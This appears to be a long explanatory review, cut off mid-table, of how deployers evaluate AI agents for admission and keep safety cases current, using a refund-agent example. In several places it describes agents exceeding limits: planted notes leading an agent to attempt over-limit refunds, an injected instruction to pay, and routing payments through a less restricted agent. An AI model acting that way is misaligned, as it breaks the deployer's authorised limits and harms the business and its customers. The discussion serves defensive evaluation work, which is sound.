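# Evaluating AI agents for admission and keeping their safety cases current in use

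## What it means to admit an agent and keep its safety under review

An AI agent is a computer system in which an artificial-intelligence model, usually a large language model, works through a task by taking actions such as looking up records, running programs, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does, therefore has to decide whether to let the agent act in its systems, and within which limits. It has to keep reviewing this *admission decision* because the agent and its surroundings change.

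Many organisations now face this decision. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that organisations are rapidly deploying agents for internal work and in customer-facing roles. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

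### The agent as a whole system

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues look for four properties instead of choosing a definition: the system works with little supervision, breaks broad goals into steps, changes things in its environment and handles varied tasks. In practice, their requirements include write access to a computer and at least three tool calls made without step-by-step instructions.

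The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides an agent into the model and a surrounding scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, also called the *harness*. The model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply any continuity, and the two together determine the agent's behaviour. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), which discusses the agent systems Claude Code, OpenClaw and CheetahClaws, concludes that comparable models in different harnesses make qualitatively different agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together.

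Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle 500 refund requests a day. The agent can read orders, issue refunds of up to 200 dollars and email customers. If each case allows one refund, the agent could pay out at most 100,000 dollars a day. That limit depends on its permissions and workload, not on how capable the model is. Without the refund tool, the same model would be an assistant that could misinform staff but could not spend money. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) make this point about read-only assistants and agents that change records in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for planning agent deployments. They conclude that tests of the model alone cannot justify either deployment.

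Yet tests of the model are often most of what a deployer can get. Staufer and colleagues found that developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents studied, and that only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on testing and risks) written for the agent itself. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, but the retailer can use only what it can see. If it builds its agent on another company's platform, it cannot inspect the underlying model either.

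### What the agent can do, tends to do and may do

A deployer needs to distinguish between an agent's capabilities, propensities and authority. A *capability* is something the agent would usually succeed at if it tried. A *propensity* is something it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to teach someone to build a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. *Authority* is what the deployer currently permits the agent to do.

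Capabilities and propensities also call for different measurements. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for test scores, in which the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, too much can do as much damage as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

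P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the result. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A very risk-averse model would not choose it, and neither would an overly risk-seeking one, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

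Across six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. Their test sets used easy multiple-choice questions and covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The results support distinguishing tendencies from capabilities, but they don't show how an agent with a payment tool will behave in its ten-thousandth case. A follow-up set of test materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes how a tester can shift a tendency up or down with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. For the retailer, this means a tendency measured under one prompt may change if the prompt is rewritten.

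The deployer decides what an agent is authorized to do, and no test of the agent can reveal that decision. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an agent may be able to perform an action, and may hold the right password for it, when the evidence no longer justifies allowing the action. He contrasts agents with employees, who are restrained by professional duty, supervision and fear for their careers even where the computer system would allow an action. An agent has no career to lose, so the deployer has to rely more on explicit limits.

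Those limits have to be enforced somewhere the model cannot override them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the permission model as the part of the harness that sorts actions into those that are automatic, those that need a user's approval, and those that are prohibited. If the retailer writes "never refund more than 200 dollars" into the prompt, that is only an attempt to influence what the model tends to do. To limit the agent's authority, the payment service has to reject every larger request.

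*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, uses a worked example with invented numbers to show the difference between an agent's tendency to break a limit and whether the limit holds. Testers plant misleading notes in the text that a refund agent reads, and in 3 of 20 trials the agent attempts a refund above its threshold. The developers then add a check on the server, outside the model. The agent is still just as prone to attempt forbidden refunds when it reads the planted notes, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through.

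(Usage varies. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), "capabilities" are explicit permissions, and "admission" is the approval of a single action by an agent already at work.)

### The admission decision and its possible results

A deployer has more choices than yes or no, and some of them arise only after the agent has started work.

| Result | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Staff go on handling all refunds |
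| Admit on trial | The agent takes 25 of the 500 daily cases for a month, and a person approves each payment |
| Admit with limits | The agent takes all 500 cases, with a cap of 200 dollars per refund |
| Widen | The cap rises to 300 dollars |
| Narrow | The cap falls to 50 dollars, or a person approves anything above that |
| Withdraw | The agent loses its access to orders, payments and email |

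The simplest published scheme reduces the decision to a single score. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of simulated tests, refers it to a person if it passes between 80% and 95%, and otherwise blocks it. This gate is easy to enforce and audit. But if the tests resembled the retailer's real cases, an agent that scored 95% would fail in about 25 cases a day, and the retailer could not tell from the score whether those failures were clumsy emails or payments to fraudsters.

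Srivastava allows five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to someone with more authority, remediate (repair and retest) and stop. Each permission to operate needs a named person behind it and an expiry date, and a missing answer never counts as a safe one. In his invented example, a repaired refund agent gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets, because nobody has evidence from realistic operation that no unauthorised refund goes through. Cuneo and colleagues add that a less independent agent may be the better commercial choice if it delivers the benefit at lower cost or exposure.

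Later changes can expand or reduce an agent's authority. Shajari treats authority as reversible, so new evidence may justify restoring or extending it, though never beyond a ceiling that the responsible person has declared. A revision can also narrow one permission and widen another, as when the retailer raises the refund cap but stops the agent from sending email without review. Describing the agent as simply more or less trusted would then be wrong. *Autonomy levels*, which grade how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it, capture only part of such a change.

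These schemes supply a vocabulary for admission decisions but very little evidence about the effects of using the schemes. Srivastava states that nobody has validated his procedure empirically, and Cuneo and colleagues illustrate theirs with a fictional bank. Neither shows that deployers who follow the procedure will have fewer incidents.

### The safety case

A deployer who admits an agent should be able to explain why. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

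*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (the claim being made), arguments, evidence and scope (the setting in which the case holds). For the refund agent, the claim might be that wrongful refunds will stay below 1,000 dollars a month. The argument might be that the payment service blocks any refund over 200 dollars whatever the model produces, that the agent seldom misreads the policy on smaller refunds, and that a weekly audit would catch a rise in errors before the losses grew. The evidence would be test records for the payment service, trial results and past audits. The scope would specify the model version, the prompt, the tools and the kind of orders. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, calls for much the same detail in the top claim and says the deployer should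 also know which changes or observations should lead to restricting the system or reviewing the evidence.

Whoever wants to use the system must show that it is safe, and it counts as unsafe until their argument is convincing. Reporting that the developer followed a recognised procedure is not enough, because the claim is about outcomes. Evidence that something did *not* happen needs special care. AISI gives the example of a red team, a group hired to break the safeguards, whose failure counts as evidence only if there is reason to think that they were able and motivated to succeed.

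Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl and colleagues connect their rise to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Some critics of safety cases argue that good ones are so hard to write and review that the method usually produces false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

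Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until retirement. They argue that most of the work on advanced AI concentrates on the moment of release and infers safety from a failure to find problems in testing. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. The criticism is fair about emphasis, though Buhl and colleagues do include an expiry in their sketch. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and harnesses and for a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

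A deployer needs a safety case that covers the whole period in which it relies on an agent, across model versions, rather than a single release. The term used here, "relationship-level safety case", is not an established one. The nearest established idea is the through-life safety case that Feakins and colleagues describe, which follows one system through its life. The retailer, however, may replace the model with one from a competing developer in the second year and still have the same refund desk, the same customers and the same responsibility for mistakes.

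### What can change while the agent keeps its name

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that ordinary safety cases assume the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents.

Some changes happen inside the agent. The *model* may change when its developer releases a new version. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one faulty update could affect many deployers at once. The *prompt* changes when somebody at the retailer adds a line about keeping customers happy, which may make the agent freer with money. A new *tool*, or a new function in an old one, lets the agent do things nobody tested. Its *memory* may fill up with past cases until the agent treats an exception made for one customer as a precedent. Shajari points to experimental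 systems in which the agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works, so a deployer's agent could change without anyone deciding to change it.

Other changes leave the agent itself the same. The *tasks* change if the retailer moves from clothing into electronics, where more refunds come close to the cap. *Users' habits* change as customers learn which complaints get paid and the employee who approves doubtful cases stops reading them. *Attackers* adapt to the defences they meet, which is why Srivastava treats any test result on misuse as valid only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about market volatility and data quality. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the case for letting the agent trade alone no longer holds, even though its model, strategy and passwords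 have not changed.

For this reason, Shajari separates *evidence validity*, which is whether evidence is authentic, sound and not out of date, from *evidence applicability*, which is whether the conditions in which it was gathered still match the present ones. A March report on clothing refunds may still be valid in June but no longer apply to a shop that now sells mostly laptops. Small changes are harder to handle because no single one looks important enough to prompt another check of applicability. Srivastava's procedure grades changes by size and by what depends on them, but he acknowledges that it does not model the accumulation of many minor ones.

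Anthropic describes how a test that first measures whether an agent can do a task at all can later be used to check whether it still does the task reliably. The retailer has to ask similar questions about the agent's authority. Before the agent's first day, the retailer must decide whether the tests justify giving it 500 cases, 200 dollars and an email account. A year later, with a different model and different customers, the retailer must decide what justifies keeping those limits.

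## How evaluation results can be turned into limits

To turn test results into limits on an agent's authority, a deployer has to decide how much harm it will accept and how much supervision it can pay for. Researchers, companies and international bodies have proposed procedures for this step. Some have tried parts of their own procedures, but none has measured the effect on incidents.

### Calculating an expected loss

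Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on past cases and sorts the results by the size of the refund. Of the 500 daily cases, 400 are small, with an average refund of 30 dollars, and the agent wrongly pays 1% of them. The other 100 are large, with an average of 120 dollars, and the agent wrongly pays 4%. The expected loss is the number of cases times the error rate times the average amount:

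- Small refunds: 400 × 0.01 × 30 = 120 dollars a day
- Large refunds: 100 × 0.04 × 120 = 480 dollars a day

The total loss is 600 dollars a day. If the retailer will tolerate only 300, it cannot let the agent handle all 500 cases alone. The retailer could not have worked out where to put the limit from the overall error rate (8 in 500, or 1.6%). Half of the errors are in large refunds, but those errors cause 80% of the loss.

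The retailer could have an employee approve every large refund. If the employee catches three in four wrongful payments, the expected loss on large refunds falls from 480 to 120 dollars and the total falls to 240, which is within the tolerance. Or staff could handle all the large refunds themselves, which would leave an expected loss of 120 dollars. The retailer could also let the agent handle up to 37 large refunds a day without approval, since each one adds 4.80 dollars to the expected loss.

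Human approval keeps the loss under 300 dollars only if the employee catches at least five of every eight wrongful large payments. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations written with the consultancy Capgemini, gives reasons to doubt that a good catch rate will last. Reviewers tire, come to defer to the agent, and may face more requests than they can read. The guide recommends rotating the approvers and regularly giving them cases with known answers. The retailer could use these cases to measure the catch rate instead of assuming it.

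The agent's error rates are also uncertain. If the 4% comes from four errors in 100 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be near 10%, and the loss would then be 420 dollars a day even with approval. The retailer also has to set a tolerance consistent with its safety case. A loss of 240 dollars a day is about 7,200 dollars a month, so the retailer could not make the earlier example's claim that wrongful refunds will stay below 1,000.

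### Rare, severe and irreversible harm

Now suppose that once in ten million cases the agent would email the customer database to a stranger, at a cost of 1 million dollars. At 500 cases a day, this adds 50 dollars to the expected daily loss. The total of 290 dollars is still within the tolerance, but the retailer should not conclude that the risk is acceptable.

No practical test could establish the figure, because the retailer would need almost 55 years to see ten million cases. If the true rate were one in a million, the leak would add an average of 500 dollars a day instead of 50, and a test of a few thousand cases could not distinguish the two rates. The average is also misleading, because the retailer would lose nothing on almost every day and 1 million dollars on one, which might bankrupt it. Much of the harm would fall on customers, and paying them would not make their addresses private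 again.

Such harm calls for a hard restriction. The retailer could limit the agent's account to opening one order at a time, with no function for exporting records or attaching files. It then doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try to leak the database, but it must still test that the restriction holds, as in Srivastava's example of forced refund attempts.

In their survey of safety and security methods, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that a deployer first set hard caps on catastrophic events and on breaches of fixed rules, then seek the best performance within those caps. They say that, as a rule of thumb, many teams doing safety-critical work accept catastrophic outcomes in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios and almost no breaches of fixed rules.

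The World Economic Forum likewise advises stricter limits on irreversible actions. It wants deployers to keep a register of consequential actions that records whether each can be reversed and who must approve it. The retailer can sometimes recover a mistaken refund but can't recall an email, so email may need the tighter limit, even though a test that counts only wrongly paid dollars would show no loss from mistaken emails.

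### Levels of autonomy

Several proposals sort permissions into levels, so that a deployer can choose from a short list instead of designing new supervision for each agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it work without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and tools. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools can have low autonomy if it keeps asking for guidance.

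*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), uses one scale for a system's capability (C1 to C5) and another for the autonomy that the organisation allows it (A1 to A5). The following table compares the allowed autonomy levels with the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe.

| Level | User's role, in Feng and colleagues | Allowed autonomy, in Zheng and colleagues |
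|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent performs single tasks when a person invokes it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent advises, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent carries out multi-step work under supervision |
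| 4 | Approver: resolves obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent pursues a goal within set constraints, and people do not approve single actions |
| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent and switch it off | The agent makes decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

The same level number can mean different things in the two schemes. At level 4, a person approves consequential actions in Feng and colleagues' scheme, while nobody approves individual actions in Zheng and colleagues' scheme. A retailer buying a "level 4" agent should therefore ask which scheme the level comes from.

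The user roles also need some adaptation for a refund desk. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who should not approve their own refund.

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make levels binding. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment, though the body could review a minor update faster.

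For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, the testers assign it level 5. If it falls short, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches that success rate, and the testers set its level by how much help it needed.

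This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but a success rate does not measure how harmful the failures are, so the result alone cannot determine how much independence the agent should have. A low level may mean that the agent needs help with the work or that its developers designed it to ask first. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the certificates or the evaluation.

In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, a reviewer first grades the capability of the whole system, since several agents working together may be able to do more than any of them alone. This grade sets the highest level at which the system may operate, so a system graded C4 may operate at A4 at most. The reviewer then considers the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions and who will answer for them, and chooses a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable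 even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the application.

ExxonMobil has applied this scheme to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The reviewers graded it C4 because it can diagnose a gap and start a repair from a general request. They limited it to A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data or waste computing resources. They did not set a lower limit because staff can check the results against the true data and reverse the repairs.

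The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company limits it to advice (A2). Its findings often depend on engineering judgement, with no independent record to check them against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment after a crew has installed it in a well.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the two deployments that the framework manages risk effectively. They give no error rates, incident counts or comparison with other ways of setting limits, so the examples show only that a company can use the scheme. The retailer can still learn from them that one agent may need more than one level. Its agent could pay small refunds at A4, where nobody approves individual payments, and handle large ones at A3, where an employee approves each payment.

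### A written authorisation for each use

A level is too coarse for an engineer to know what to block or an auditor to know what to check. The World Economic Forum proposes a more detailed record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation writes a separate profile for each workflow in which it uses an agent, so the retailer would need a second profile if it also used the agent to order stock. The profile has seven sections, which the retailer might fill in as follows.

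| Section | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Decides refunds on clothing orders and passes injury complaints to staff; the head of customer service is responsible |
| B. Operating context | Works with the order, payment and email systems and with customers' names and addresses |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May pay small refunds, needs approval for large ones, and may never pay more than 200 dollars |
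| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment service holds large refunds for approval and rejects any above 200 dollars |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results by refund size, and the results needed before the cap may rise |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Errors found in weekly audits, and every change of model, prompt or tool |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Names of those who approved the use, and the date of the next review |

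The organisation completes the profile in three phases. In the design phase, it finishes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests. It assigns a risk grade only after specifying the tools and permissions, because these affect the risk. The phase ends when the person responsible for the deployment and the person responsible for its risks both approve the draft.

During preparation, engineers build the controls and check that nobody can bypass them in normal operation. Testers run the planned evaluations in a copy of the working environment where the agent can't take irreversible actions. The organisation also starts its monitoring and rehearses pausing the agent, revoking its access and undoing its work. The responsible people sign the release only after these steps are complete.

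Once the agent is in use, the organisation repeats the tests at set intervals and records incidents and near misses. It may expand the agent's authority only when the agent passes a *promotion gate*, which requires new test evidence and new signatures. To let the agent pay large refunds without approval, the retailer would have to define in advance what results would justify this.

Under the guide, a deployer can also cap the agent's spending, the cost of each task and how often the agent may act. When one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Otherwise the refund agent could get round its limits by asking a less restricted agent to make the payment.

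The World Economic Forum based the profile on workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, and reports no results from organisations that have used it. The profile requires thresholds that suit the grade of risk but gives no method for calculating them, which leaves the hardest step to the deployer.

### The operational envelope and its simulations

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, whose approval gate appeared earlier, puts limits in a form that software can check. It defines an *operational envelope*, the space within which testers have certified an agent to work, as a set of five components:

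E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π is the set of permitted actions, such as reading an order or paying a refund.
- Σ is the set of subjects the agent may deal with, such as clothing returns.
- Φ contains conditions that must always hold, for instance that the agent never reveals one customer's order to another.
- Γ contains the laws and regulations that apply.
- Λ is the autonomy level, from L0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to L3, where it acts alone and reports afterwards.

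An agent leaves the envelope if any step it takes violates one of the first four conditions, even if the final result is good.

The paper also adds a rule linking autonomy to testing. If level j is higher than level i, then

|S(Λ_j)| > |S(Λ_i)| and θ_pass(Λ_j) > θ_pass(Λ_i)

where |S| is the number of test scenarios and θ_pass is the share that the agent must pass. The rule makes sense, because at higher levels fewer people stand ready to catch a mistake. But the paper presents it as a design requirement and does not test it. Nor does the rule say how many more scenarios or how much higher a pass mark would be enough, and the paper's own marks of 95% and 80% do not vary with the level.

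The paper's simulations instead compare ways of generating test scenarios. A language model wrote scenarios under four conditions that differed in the information it received. In the condition with the most information, it received an *ontology*, a structured database of an industry's concepts and rules, from which the researchers held back 30% of the regulations. The scenarios covered finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each condition in each of these five settings, the model wrote three sets of 30 scenarios, for a total of 1,800. The researchers then checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered, and how many of 25 planted faults they exposed when run.

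| Information given to the model writing the tests | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented types of user, combined with test categories | 33% | 53% |
| Text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology gave the widest coverage, but only its advantage over the invented users remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That advantage appeared again when two other models wrote the scenarios. The paper found no significant differences in fault detection. The ontology scenarios exposed only 40% of the faults when the original model wrote them, but 51% and 56% when the other two did.

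Even the best method covered fewer than half of the requirements, whereas the paper's own standard for a certificate is 95%. An agent could therefore pass every scenario in such a set and still break a rule that none of them tested, which matters for anyone who sets a limit from a pass rate. The comparison also calls for caution, because the same model wrote the main set of scenarios and served as judge throughout, and the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist and founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. Most importantly for a deployer, nobody followed certified agents into use to see whether they worked safely.

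### Staged gates

Since no single test is enough, Qi and colleagues recommend a series of stages in which the agent faces more realistic conditions and has more power to cause harm. It moves on only if it meets the requirements of each stage. For the retailer, the stages might look like this:

1. *Offline tests.* The agent handles recorded cases, including every failure the retailer already knows about. It must break no fixed rule and must not repeat a serious past failure.
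2. *Simulation and sandbox.* The agent works in an imitation shop with fake customers and a fake payment service. Testers look for unsafe actions that the agent attempts unprompted, and they separately try to trick it into bypassing its controls.
3. *Shadow mode.* The agent receives real requests and proposes decisions, but staff make the actual payments.
4. *Small-scale use.* The agent pays refunds in a few real cases, and the retailer restores the old arrangement if errors or blocked actions rise sharply.

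Monitoring continues after that, and each new failure goes into the offline tests. Qi and colleagues also advise checking hard rules with ordinary software and using language-model judges only for matters of degree, because a fluent explanation can mislead these judges.

Shadow mode can expose problems that invented cases miss. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an agent that screened new customers in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation test later flagged the cause, a setting that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. This is a single anecdote, but a general benchmark would be unlikely to include this kind of local detail.

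Shadow mode can't show the retailer how customers would adapt to the agent, because the agent's decisions have no effect and customers can't learn which complaints it pays. Small-scale use provides some of this evidence, but slowly. If the agent takes 25 of the 500 daily cases for 30 days, in the usual mixture, it will handle 600 small refunds and 150 large ones. At the error rates assumed earlier, the retailer should expect about six wrongful payments of each kind. It would notice if the agent were wrong in a quarter of large cases, but it could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 6%.

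The survey assembles these stages from engineering practice and earlier research. It does not compare deployers who use them with deployers who don't.

### From evidence to a decision

After all these tests, the retailer still has to combine the results. An average is risky, because a high score for helpfulness can offset a serious security fault. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, offers an index intended to prevent this. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, and the index is part of its evaluation software. The index gives an agent four scores out of 100: for its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), its compliance with rules (C) and the organisation's control over it (G). With equal weights, the combined score is

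(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

This is a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. Scores of 99, 99, 99 and 10 have an ordinary average of about 77 but a geometric mean of about 56. Certain faults, such as a critical safety failure or missing evidence of compliance, also trigger a *hard block*, which keeps the final score below the level needed for release whatever the other scores are.

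Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, combining three models, two industries, and either weak or full instructions and controls. He calculated each score from 25 turns of adversarial testing, then gave the agent a separate ten-turn exam. Configurations that passed the exam almost always had higher index scores than those that failed. The index scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

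He reports that the behaviour score alone reached only 0.80 and takes this as evidence that the other three scores add something, but his published figures don't support that conclusion. Every configuration that failed the exam scored about 52 or lower on behaviour, and every one that passed scored 96 or higher, so behaviour alone would have ranked every pass above every failure. The hard block changed none of the 12 final scores, because the blocked configurations were already below the cap. There is still a good logical case for not letting an average hide a severe fault, but this experiment doesn't strengthen it. The exam also used more test traps from the same software, not incidents from real use.

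*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a later specification, bases the release decision on a chain of steps instead of a score. The chain runs from evidence to a named type of behaviour, then to a claim, a judgement of proof and finally a decision. Suppose testers hide an instruction in a customer's message telling the refund agent to pay 150 dollars. The message is evidence of an attempted attack, but it does not prove that the agent obeyed. To prove that, the testers need a record of something the agent did, such as its call to the payment service.

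A claim counts as proven only if it meets three conditions:

- Software or an identified person decided it. A language model's opinion is not enough, even if several models agree.
- It cites a precisely located record that can show what the agent did.
- It observes exactly the behaviour in question, or a narrower sign of that behaviour that recurred in every repeat test.

The possible decisions are pass, review and block. Only a proven failure or a use the deployer has prohibited leads to a block. If the score is too low but no failure is proven, a person has to review the case. An unknown result never counts as a pass.

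Bousetouane acknowledges a drawback of the strict standard of proof. Some harmful errors, such as an invented medical fact, may be detectable only by a language model or a person who understands the text. If the only evidence were a language model's judgment, the agent would be sent to review instead of being blocked. The specification comes with software that applies these rules. In its demonstration runs, the same type of failure led to a block in one case and to review in another, depending on whether it recurred. These runs show that a computer can apply the rules consistently, but they cannot show that the resulting decisions make agents safer.

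Such a chain makes the retailer's decision easier to audit, but it ends in pass, review or block, which doesn't determine whether the cap should be 50 dollars or 200. To set the cap, the retailer still needs something like the expected-loss calculation, along with restrictions on harms it will not accept at any frequency.

### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

The figures of 95%, 0.1% and 300 dollars could all be criticized as arbitrary, and the proposals largely concede this. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* calls its 95% and 80% thresholds illustrative, and no agent in its pilot reached 95%. Bousetouane's thresholds for the index are default settings for an experiment. The danger is that other deployers will mistake a precise guess for a measurement and copy it without asking where it came from.

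Stating a threshold lets people challenge it. If the retailer writes down a tolerance of 300 dollars, its finance director can argue for 200 and see at once that the plan with human approval, at 240, would fail. The customer-service manager can dispute the assumption that employees catch three errors in four. Both would have little to challenge if the retailer said only that the agent had performed well enough.

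A procedure that omits the number still requires someone to choose a limit. Zheng and colleagues' procedure depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which they leave to the company's existing questionnaires and reviewers to decide. Without a number, an outsider will find it harder to see what limit the reviewers apply, or to tell whether it has changed over time.

This reply justifies stating a threshold but doesn't show what its value should be. It also works only if the retailer chooses the threshold before it sees the results. If the retailer raised its tolerance to 650 dollars after calculating a loss of 600, the test would no longer constrain its decision. Deployers would have to compare the thresholds they set with the incidents that followed to learn whether 300 dollars or a 95% pass mark was sensible. The pre-deployment paper lists that comparison as future work.

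## What tests before admission measure and how well they predict

The retailer calculated its expected loss by assuming that the agent's error rates in use would match those in tests (1% for small refunds and 4% for large ones). This is reasonable only if the tests measure the right property and their results carry over to real work. Researchers have studied whether tests measure the right property mainly on public benchmarks. The most detailed study of whether results carry over to real work comes from one developer, OpenAI, using its own data.

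### Why an average success rate is not enough

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability, not reliability. They hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with evidence, a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. The definition of failure can change the result a great deal. They would count the refund agent as reliable when it notices that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to staff, but would count a right decision reached through invalid reasoning as a failure.

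An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of test runs. The first fails on all returns of orders paid for with gift cards, which make up a tenth of the cases, and handles the rest correctly. The second fails one time in ten on every kind of case. The retailer can make the first agent safe by sending gift-card orders to staff, but it can't do the same for the second because no particular kind of case accounts for the failures.

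Repeated runs reveal the difference. If the second agent's runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at the same case is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So the second agent would succeed in all eight attempts in only about 43% of cases, while the first would do so in 90%. Developers sometimes report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is a higher figure. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. That figure is useful for a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not for a retailer who can't take back the wrong payments made in the failed attempts.

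Error rates can be multiplied only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The retailer could have a second copy of its agent check every large refund. If each copy erred in 4% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.16% of cases. But if they always erred on the same cases, both would be wrong in 4%, as often as one copy alone.

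### Measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions vary. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. *Safety*, in the paper's narrow sense, is whether it keeps to its rules and how bad any violations are. The researchers measure these properties with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1.

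| Property | What the score covers | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Cost, time and other resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean |
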